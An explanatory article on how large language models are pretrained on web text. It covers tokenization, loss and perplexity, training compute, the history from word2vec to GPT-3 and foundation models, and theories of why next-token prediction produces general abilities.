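# Unsupervised Pretraining on Web-Scale Text

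## What happens when a model is pretrained on text?

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Its developers train it rather than writing its knowledge into it. They start with a network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input, are random. They run it over trillions of words, mostly from the web, and after each batch they adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the words that actually came next. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. Nobody has labelled the text, called the corpus, for a task such as judging whether reviews are favourable or matching French words to English ones. Shorter stages afterwards turn the network into a chatbot or a coding agent.

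### One training step

A network computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in a sample of text into a new entry until the vocabulary is big enough. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. According to Barolo, models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", a well-known failure, because they received the word as a few tokens instead of individual letters.

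The network is nearly always a transformer, which represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last block, a final layer computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

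Take Barolo's illustration. After the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", 3% to "students", and less to thousands of other tokens. Suppose the document in the corpus goes on with "students". Training needs only one number from that whole distribution, the 3%, and the loss at this position is its negative logarithm, −ln 0.03, or about 3.5. Had the document gone on with "participants", the loss would have been about 2.5. (Barolo describes the step as a comparison between a sampled token and the correct one, which is slightly off: computing the loss involves no sampling.)

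Next comes the adjustment. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly; this set of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if it is the token that came next. The gradient is therefore −0.97 for "students", which came next, and 0.08 for "participants", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. When the model already gives the right token a probability of 99%, the gradient is close to zero. Backpropagation carries these gradients back through all the blocks to the parameters that produced the scores.

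Attention reaches only backwards, so a single pass over a passage yields a prediction at every position, each based on the real text before it and never on the model's own earlier output. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI for which nearly everything was published. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on passages of 8,192 tokens in batches of about 8 million tokens, so each step averaged the gradient over roughly a thousand passages. Training on 5.5 trillion tokens took a little under 700,000 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006 and then fell slowly, because large updates help early in training but do damage later.

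### Loss and perplexity

For a text of T tokens, the objective is to minimise

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t given the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over all T positions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the separate losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, and their mean is 1.39.

Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here e^1.39, or 4. This means the model did as well as a uniform guess among four tokens at each position. The calculation is easier to follow with base-2 logarithms, where the three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits, the mean is 2 bits, and the perplexity is 2², which is again 4.

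The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lowering the third probability from 0.125 to 0.001 raises the perplexity of the text from 4 to 20, even though the other two predictions are as good as before. No model can get the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because what someone has written so far rarely determines what they write next. The starting loss is easy to work out from the vocabulary size. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download) with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. A network that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a perplexity of 151,936 and a loss of 11.9 nats.

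Perplexities are only comparable between models that share a tokenizer, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer tokens leaves fewer but harder predictions. Reflection AI therefore plots Beam's training loss in bits per byte (the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text), and Ettinger and colleagues use the same measure to compare small trial models. If the three tokens above cover 12 bytes in total, their 6 bits of loss come to 0.5 bits per byte, however a tokenizer divides the text.

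### Unsupervised, self-supervised, masked

In supervised learning, people label each example with the right answer, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. Unsupervised learning traditionally means finding structure in data without such answers, for instance by sorting it into groups or estimating the probability distribution it came from. Pretraining fits this traditional meaning quite well, because a model that predicts each next token well also estimates how probable whole texts are. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

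The word "unsupervised" is an odd description of a training step. The model receives an input and is penalized for giving the one right answer a low probability, as in a supervised classifier with 150,000 classes. The right answer is simply the next token in the text. Many researchers therefore prefer the term "self-supervised". Barolo, who is one of them, points out that a page of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand labelled examples at no labelling cost. The choice of name doesn't affect the mathematics, but either name could mislead if it suggested that people don't influence the result. People choose the sources, and they train classifiers to score documents and decide which ones to keep.

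Masked prediction, the method behind Google's BERT, also takes its answers from the text. Training hides some of the words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the context on both sides. In the sentence "She walked to the ___ and tied up her boat", a masked model can use the word "boat" to predict "jetty" or "bank". A next-token model sees only the words before the blank, so it also has to give probability to words like "shop", "station" and "kitchen".

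Masked models see the text on both sides of a gap, which helps when analysing a finished text, and Barolo lists classification and sentiment analysis as their usual uses. Next-token prediction has two advantages. It yields a training signal at every position, while masking yields one only at the masked positions. The trained model can also write text. It produces a distribution over possible next tokens, and a program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

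### From base model to assistant

Ettinger and colleagues train the Olmo 3 base model in three stages, and Reflection AI follows broadly the same order. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens from a more selective mix of the best pretraining text, maths and code problems, question-and-answer material, instructions and written-out reasoning. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, rich in long documents, then extends the amount of text the model can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to about 65,000. In all three stages, the model is trained to predict the next token.

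Post-training changes the training data and, in later stages, the objective. It begins with fine-tuning on example conversations, which still uses the next-token loss. Preference training then uses pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward, for example because a sum is correct or a program passes its tests.

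Suppose a base model is given the text "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" It continues the text as it would any other document. On the web, such a question often opens a forum post, so the model may well continue with "It's my grandmother's linen one and I've already tried ironing it. Any ideas welcome, the party is on Saturday." On another run, it might produce five more household questions, as on the index page of an advice site. An assistant trained from the same base model would tell the user to let the wax harden, scrape off what comes away, and press the rest into brown paper with a warm iron. The base model can often produce that answer too if the prompt makes an answer likely to come next, for instance by adding "Answer:" after the question.

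Runs differ because each token is a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn, by dividing every score before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two tokens, so in Barolo's example the odds of "participants" against "students" rise from 8:3 to 64:9.

What counts as a base model is partly a matter of labelling. Olmo 3 Base's midtraining mix already includes instructions and worked reasoning, which its developers added to prepare the model for post-training. *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, praises the company for releasing "true base models", which have had no fine-tuning data and no annealing (the final lowering of the learning rate). The distinction matters for studying what plain web text does to a model, because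 a base model's polite answers may come from a few billion midtraining tokens chosen for that purpose.

### The size of a recent run

The training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is among the best documented for a model of its size, because Ettinger and colleagues released the corpus, code, training logs and intermediate versions along with the finished model. It was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 35,000 years to read at 300 tokens a minute without stopping. All the stages up to the base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9 more. At $2 per GPU-hour (a GPU is the processor that does the arithmetic), the total cost is $2.75 million. This covers training with the finished recipe but excludes most of the experiments used to develop it.

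Beam is newer and larger. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 feed-forward networks, called experts, but use only 8 of them for each token, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active at a time. It was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, an average of 1.7 passes, or epochs, over the text.

| | Olmo 3 32B | Beam |
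|---|---|---|
| Documented by | Ettinger and colleagues | Reflection AI |
| Parameters | 32 billion, all active | 501.3 billion, 23.4 billion active |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.5 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Hardware | 512, then 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs | 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs |
| Duration of pretraining | about 45 days | under four weeks |
| Compute, estimated | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

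The last row uses the rule of thumb that compute, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and computing the gradient takes about four more operations. The rule ignores the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the passage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, uses this rule. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on assembling a multilingual corpus of 20 trillion tokens, also uses it and counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models.

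That convention explains why Beam took only about three times as much compute as Olmo 3 32B, despite having almost sixteen times as many parameters. Doubling the number of tokens raises the product as much as doubling the number of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has a quarter of Olmo 3 32B's parameters but used more compute, 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *UberWeb*'s table, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

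Outsiders have to estimate such figures even for the most open models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases against 24 disclosure criteria for pretraining. Scores ranged from 1 to 18. Olmo 3 met 17 criteria, but it was not one of the two releases credited with stating the compute of their final training run. Some reports gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough detail on method or training stage to satisfy that criterion. None of the 27 releases that offered little beyond weights met more than 10 criteria. The audit did not cover closed models. According to Barolo, their developers usually share basics such as the size of the corpus or its main sources but keep the detailed composition private. Independent researchers use models like Olmo to check most of what they can about pretraining.

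## How did unlabelled text replace labelled examples?

Until about 2018, researchers usually built a language system by collecting labelled examples of one task and designing a network for it. For question answering, Stanford researchers had crowdworkers write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages and mark the answers. For textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), another Stanford dataset contained about 550,000 labelled sentence pairs. The leading systems for the two tasks had different architectures, and neither could perform the other's task. Most of each network started from random parameters, so it had to learn both English and the task from the same examples. Few tasks had that many examples. RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, had about 2,500, and most languages other than English had almost no labelled data.

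Between 2013 and 2020, a series of experiments moved more and more of this learning onto plain text.

### Word vectors

The bottom layer of a language network turns each word into a vector. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a fast method, later known as word2vec, for learning that layer from unlabelled text. Its skip-gram version takes a word and predicts the words around it, up to ten positions away. Its continuous bag-of-words version averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it to predict the missing word. Both leave out the hidden layer that accounted for most of the computation in earlier neural language models. Learning good vectors from 1.6 billion words took less than a day, while an older recurrent model had needed about eight weeks on a single processor for 320 million.

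Words that occur in similar company end up with similar vectors, and some relations between words become directions in the space. Subtract the vector for "man" from the one for "king", add the one for "woman", and the nearest word is "queen". Mikolov and colleagues wrote nearly 20,000 questions of this type. Skip-gram got 55% of the questions about meaning exactly right, against 9% for the recurrent model trained on the same text. (The search skips the words in the question itself, which flatters the result, since the nearest vector is often one of those.)

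Many researchers now downloaded word vectors as a ready-made bottom layer for their networks. But these vectors contain no information about word order, and Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that nobody can get the meaning of "Air Canada" by combining "Air" and "Canada". Each word also has only one vector, so "play" has the same vector whether it means a play on Broadway or a play in baseball. Researchers still needed labelled examples to train the layers above, which combine words into sentences.

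### Pretraining the whole network

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained those upper layers too, using an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and updates a running memory. LSTMs were hard to train on long documents, and training often broke down when the network got bigger. Dai and Le first trained theirs without labels, either to predict the next word or to read a whole document into one vector and write it out again. They then initialized an ordinary classifier with the resulting parameters.

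On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as favourable or unfavourable, the read-and-rewrite method cut the error rate from 13.5% with random initial parameters to 7.2%, slightly better than the previous record. Dai and Le's experiment on Rotten Tomatoes, a smaller set of one-sentence reviews, is more informative. Pretraining on the dataset's own sentences didn't help, but pretraining on 7.9 million film reviews from Amazon cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. When they used the same reviews only to make word vectors, the error was 23.3%, so the gain must have come from the layers that combine words.

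Another group had tackled the same task by adding sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases. Its best network got the error down to 14.6%. Dai and Le used none of those labels, but still beat the six other methods that did. They concluded that unlabelled text is much cheaper than labels and can partly make up for a lack of them. They hadn't shown that any text would do, because their unlabelled reviews were the same sort of writing as the labelled ones.

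Two papers in early 2018 used general text. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, trained two LSTM language models on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and one to predict the previous word. They froze these models and fed their internal vectors into existing task networks as extra input. Each word's vector, called an ELMo representation, depends on the whole sentence. For example, they took the word "play" from a sentence about a baseball player's spectacular play and looked for its nearest match in a collection of labelled text. The match came from another sentence about baseball. When "play" came from a sentence about an actress signing for a Broadway play, the match came from a sentence about actors.

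Adding ELMo gave the best results to date on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. In question answering, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. In semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom), a network with ELMo trained on 1% of the examples did about as well as the same network without it trained on 10%. The network with ELMo also needed only 10 passes over the labelled data to beat a score that the plain network took 486 passes to reach. Each task still kept its own architecture, with ELMo as an input.

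Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, wanted to get rid of the separate architectures. They borrowed their approach from computer vision, where by then researchers usually fine-tuned a network that had already learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large dataset, rather than training one from scratch. Earlier attempts to do this with language had mostly failed. Howard and Ruder blamed the training technique rather than the idea, because a language model fine-tuned on a small dataset quickly forgot what it had learned.

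ULMFiT had three steps. The first trained an LSTM to predict the next word on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. The second continued the same training on text from the target task, ignoring its labels. The third added a small classifier on top and trained it with the labels. To preserve the general knowledge in the lower layers, this step unfroze the network one layer at a time from the top and gave the lower layers smaller learning rates.

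With 100 labelled IMDB reviews, ULMFiT matched a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second step, it matched one trained on 10,000. With 100 labelled news articles to sort by topic, it matched a network trained from scratch on 20 times as many, or 50 times as many when it also trained on unlabelled articles.

The IMDB dataset gives a record of the whole period, because Dai and Le and Howard and Ruder both tested on it with all 25,000 labels:

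| What the network learned before it saw labels | Year | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2015 | 13.50% |
| Word vectors | 2015 | 10.00% |
| Predicting the next word in film reviews | 2015 | 7.64% |
| Rewriting film reviews | 2015 | 7.24% |
| Predicting the next word in Wikipedia, then in film reviews | 2018 | 4.6% |

Pretraining on Wikipedia explains only part of the result in the last row. In a separate test on held-out reviews, Howard and Ruder's error was 5.00% with the Wikipedia step and 5.63% without it, so better LSTMs and fine-tuning probably account for most of the progress since 2015. The Wikipedia step helped far more when labelled data was scarce. On a set of about 5,500 questions sorted by type, leaving it out raised the error from 5.69% to 10.67%.

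### GPT-1 and BERT

In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a transformer in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Their model, now known as GPT-1 and the first in OpenAI's series, had 12 blocks and 117 million parameters. They trained it to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them fantasy, romance and adventure. They wanted long stretches of continuous prose, whereas ELMo had learned from shuffled sentences. They made 100 passes over the books, while Beam averaged 1.7 passes over its corpus in 2026.

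Radford and colleagues rewrote the inputs to avoid designing a network for each task. An entailment question became a single sequence, with a separator token between the first sentence and the second. A multiple-choice question became one sequence for each candidate answer, and the model scored them all. The only new parameters were the vectors for the separators and a final layer that produced the label. Fine-tuning then adjusted the whole model, usually in three passes over the labelled data.

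GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating systems built for a single task. One of the larger gains, from 77.6% to 86.5%, was on choosing the right ending for a short story, a task that suits a model pretrained on novels. On RTE, it scored 56.0%, below an older system's 61.7%. RTE has few labelled examples, so pretraining had not removed the need for labels.

To test what pretraining on books contributed, Radford and colleagues also trained the same transformer on the labelled data alone. Its average score over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. An LSTM pretrained and fine-tuned in the same way as the original transformer scored 69.1, so pretraining added about 15 points and the transformer architecture about 6. Without pretraining, sentiment accuracy dropped only from 91.3% to 84.0%, but the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical dropped from 45.4 to 18.9, presumably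 because a few thousand labelled sentences are too few to learn English grammar from.

A short experiment near the end of the paper mattered more than its record benchmark results. Radford and colleagues tested the model on tasks before any fine-tuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether "positive" or "negative" was the more probable next word. On several tasks tested without fine-tuning, the results improved steadily as pretraining went on.

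Most of the field took a different approach at first. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described Google's masked-word model. The researchers selected 15% of the tokens for the model to predict and replaced most of them with a mask symbol. Because that symbol would never occur in real tasks, they left some of the selected tokens unchanged and swapped others for random words. The model also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. Its 3.3-billion-word training corpus combined English Wikipedia with the type of books that GPT-1 had used.

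The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, set records on 11 tasks. It scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests with one overall score, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. On RTE, where GPT-1 had scored poorly, it reached 70.1%. Devlin and colleagues gave the smaller version 110 million parameters to match GPT-1, and it also beat GPT-1. BERT was trained on Wikipedia as well as books, however, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from masking.

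Anyone could download BERT and reproduce any of its published results in an hour on one of Google's AI processors. After BERT, people normally started a language project by taking a pretrained network, adding an output layer and fine-tuning it on a few thousand labelled examples, rather than by designing a new network. This still required labels, and each task ended up with its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

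### GPT-2 and the turn to the web

Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) followed up the small experiment from the GPT-1 paper in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained a much larger model, GPT-2, and tested it without any fine-tuning. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019).

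Books and Wikipedia no longer offered enough variety, but a raw crawl of the web contained too much junk. Radford and colleagues used votes on Reddit, a discussion site, to filter for quality. They collected only pages linked from posts that other users' votes had given a score of at least 3. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. The resulting dataset, WebText, came to 40 gigabytes.

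The most striking test used CoQA, a set of conversations in which someone asks questions about a passage. The prompt contained the passage, the conversation so far and a cue for the next answer. GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers. It had trained on no CoQA examples, but it matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, which had trained on more than 127,000.

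Other results were much weaker. Radford and colleagues had the model summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", to the end of each one. By the usual measure, the summaries were barely better than three random sentences from the article. Translations from French into English scored 11.5 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, while the best system trained without translated pairs scored 33.5. However, WebText contained only about 10 megabytes of French, because Radford and colleagues had tried to filter out non-English text.

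OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called these abilities "rudimentary", and none was good enough to use. They were interesting because a model trained only to predict web text could do the tasks at all. The proposed explanation was that web pages already contain many examples of people translating, summarising and answering questions. Larger models also scored higher. OpenAI feared malicious use, so it released smaller versions first and published the full model that November.

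### T5 and GPT-3

By late 2019 there were many ways to pretrain a model, and new papers tended to change several things at once. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) set out to compare the options one at a time. Their model, Google's T5, treated every task as text in and text out. A prompt might begin with "translate English to German:" or contain a pair of sentences to compare, and the model always answered in text, even when the answer was a category label. Because every task could use the same architecture and loss, Raffel and colleagues could vary the objective, the corpus (mainly C4, a filtered web crawl) or the network design while holding the rest fixed.

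In the T5 experiments, hiding spans of text and training the model to write the missing words worked better than next-token prediction for models that would later be fine-tuned. Skipping pretraining lowered the average GLUE score from 83.3 to 66.2, but it made practically no difference to English-to-French translation, where the BLEU score was 39.8 either way. That task came with tens of millions of translated sentence pairs, and unlabelled text adds little when there are already that many labelled examples. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, set records on 18 of 24 tasks after fine-tuning.

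If everyone had gone on fine-tuning, T5's results would have favoured masking. OpenAI stuck with next-token prediction and dropped the fine-tuning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, which DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found to be far too few for a model of that size. The text came from five sources:

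| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (a public web crawl), filtered | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2, an enlarged WebText | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

Brown and colleagues sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so each source's share of the training text didn't match its size. Training went through Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of the crawl. Their paper hardly describes the two book collections.

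Users gave GPT-3 a task by writing it into the prompt. A "zero-shot" prompt contained only an instruction or a question, while a "few-shot" prompt also contained as many solved examples as fitted into 2,048 tokens, typically between 10 and 100. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and it did not change the model's parameters.

On CoQA, where GPT-2 had scored 55, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with a few. The best fine-tuned system scored 90.7. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model had to answer from memory, GPT-3 got 64.3% right without examples and 71.2% with them, which beat fine-tuned models working under the same restriction. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model. On the part of SuperGLUE that asks whether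 a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance.

Some of these scores could have come from test questions that were already on the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove text that overlapped with the tests from the corpus, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. They rescored the tests using only questions with no detected overlap, and most scores changed little.

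In 2020, fine-tuning still gave better results on most tasks, but GPT-3 made it easier to try a new one. Using BERT for a new task required collecting labels and running another round of training, while someone with no training in machine learning could type out a few examples for GPT-3 in minutes. After GPT-3, task-specific training looked like an optional step that might improve accuracy somewhat.

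### "Foundation models"

In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford proposed the name "foundation model" for models of this kind. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition covers both BERT and GPT-3, and isn't restricted to text.

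The name reflected Bommasani and colleagues' expectation that a small number of models would underlie most AI applications. Improvements to one of these models would then benefit everything built on it, but its flaws would spread just as widely. The researchers also stressed that abilities such as in-context learning had appeared without anyone designing them, which made it hard to know what else a model could do or how it might fail. They saw this as a reason for universities to study such models, at a time when only a few companies could afford to train the largest ones.

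At the Stanford workshop held to launch the idea, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called these models "castles in the air". He was thinking of how children learn by seeing, moving and handling objects before they talk, and he doubted that the words of a system trained only on text referred to anything. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2021) complained in *Has AI Found a New Foundation?* that Stanford had mostly given pretrained language models a grander name. They argued that a foundation has to be safe to build on, and that models that produced fluent nonsense didn't meet that standard.

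The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Bommasani and colleagues had called the models incomplete in their abstract, and they chose the word "foundation" because developers were already building on the models, whether or not that was wise. Marcus and Davis mainly disputed whether it was wise. Malik's objection was more fundamental, since it would apply to a model trained on any amount of text.

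## Why does predicting text produce general abilities?

Researchers have offered several explanations for why next-token training produced a model as versatile as GPT-3, and most of them could be true at once. Some critics accept the test results but deny that a system trained on text alone understands anything.

### Tasks inside ordinary text

Radford and colleagues attributed GPT-2's abilities to the examples of tasks in its training text. One passage in WebText quotes a Canadian politician's French post, "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose", and translates it as "Lie lie and something will always remain." A model that can translate French gives those English words a higher probability than one that can't. This lowers its loss on the passage, so training favours parameters that let it translate.

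Radford and colleagues also put the argument more formally. Doing a task means estimating p(output | input, task), and ordinary language can express the task, input and output as one sequence, such as "translate to French", an English sentence and its French version. A supervised translation system minimizes the loss on the tokens of the French sentence, while pretraining minimizes the same loss on every token, including those. A model with the lowest possible loss on all the text would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on every task demonstrated in it. But training may not get near that minimum, and in their preliminary experiments, models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from explicit supervision.

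Translation is a good test case because a program can find translated sentences in a corpus and remove them. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, translated surprisingly well although nobody had deliberately given it translations to learn from. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked through its training text for passages that mix English with any of 44 other languages, then matched sentences with the same meaning. Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated sentence, but these yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs.

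They then trained smaller models with and without those pairs. For languages with plenty of text, such as French and German, removing the pairs lowered the score of a model with 1 billion parameters by 7.4 BLEU points when it translated into English without examples. A model with 8 billion parameters lost only 2 to 3 points in several of the tests. The search couldn't detect translated words and phrases shorter than a sentence, so some demonstrations remained in the training data. Larger models apparently need fewer demonstrations or make better use of the ones that remained.

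The corpus also affected which prompts worked best. Researchers usually prompted for a translation with the language's English name, as in "French:", but the web pages often used its native name, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues switched to native names, the share of PaLM's output in the right language rose from 69% to 97% for translations out of English.

More recent experiments support this. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing bilingual documents cut BLEU scores by 56%, and adding translated text back recovered most of the drop. Scores on commonsense and other reasoning tests hardly changed, as expected if bilingual pages mainly demonstrate translation. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received all its translated sentences at the start of training learned to translate between English and Chinese,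 then lost the ability completely once those sentences ran out. A model may lose a skill it learned early if nothing later in the corpus requires it.

### Prediction as compression

Demonstrations don't explain how a model handles material that its corpus barely contains. A more general argument starts from information theory. Any model that predicts text can also compress it without loss, and better predictions make a smaller file.

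The method is called arithmetic coding. An encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual first symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) illustrates this with the string "AIXI". The example model gives A a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36. After the last symbol, the encoder stores a binary number that identifies the remaining interval. A decoder with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text.

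The width of the final interval is the product of all the probabilities, and identifying an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w bits. The length of the file is therefore the model's total loss on the text, in bits. For a loss in nats per token, the conversion is

bits per character = loss ÷ (0.693 × characters per token)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a loss of 2.0 nats and 4.4 characters per token, this gives 0.66 bits per character. A plain text file uses 8 bits for each English character, so the model would shrink it to about 8% of its original size.

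DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, does about that well. Delétang and colleagues compared it with gzip, a general-purpose compressor, and with PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and audio. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
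|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla even better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla learned mainly from text but compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. A small transformer trained on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of both, because the confident predictions it had learned to make did not fit pixels or sound. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's success to in-context learning, in which the model picked up the statistics of each sample from the part it had already processed.

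Compression also suggests why a model trained on a huge corpus learns general patterns. At two bytes per parameter, Olmo 3 32B takes up 64 gigabytes, while its 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens come to roughly 24 terabytes of text. The parameters can hold only a small part of that text word for word, so lowering the loss across the whole corpus requires learning patterns that apply to many passages, such as the rules of grammar or a method of addition.

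However, the equivalence between prediction and compression doesn't determine which patterns a model will find. It holds for bad predictors as well as good ones. For example, Delétang and colleagues used gzip to generate images, which came out very noisy. Chinchilla is also impractical as a compressor, because a recipient without the model would need its 140 gigabytes of parameters to unpack one gigabyte of text.

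### Inferring the task from a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a reason why next-token training would lead to in-context learning. Documents tend to stay on one course: a biography usually goes on being a biography. Predicting the next sentence well therefore involves inferring what kind of document this is. Xie and colleagues call that hidden property the document's concept. An ideal predictor considers every concept and weights it by its probability given the text so far:

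p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. One of their prompts lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Suppose the model starts with even odds between text that gives people's nationalities and text that gives their occupations, and that each example is four times as probable under the first. After two examples the odds are 16 to 1, and after five they are more than 1,000 to 1. "Polish" becomes a much better guess than "a physicist".

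Prompts differ from ordinary documents, though. A real biography would go on to Einstein's work rather than jump to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that the model still infers the right concept as the number of examples grows, if each example provides more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps can cancel out. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence.

They tested this on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts, each with its own rules for which symbol tends to follow which. Transformers and LSTMs trained on this text became more accurate with more and longer examples in the prompt. When the training text contained only one concept, extra examples made no difference. Text with random transitions between symbols didn't produce in-context learning either, so variety alone wasn't enough.

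In one comparison, an LSTM had a slightly higher loss on held-out text than the best transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but got 96% of the prompts right, compared with the transformer's 85%. Models that compress text almost equally well can evidently differ a lot in what they can do with a prompt.

The models also failed on prompts drawn from concepts that were missing in their training text. If large language models worked the same way, they could recognize familiar tasks from a prompt but never learn a new one. Later work casts doubt on such a strict limit. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes transformers that behaved like Bayesian predictors and still generalized to classes of functions that weren't in their pretraining data.

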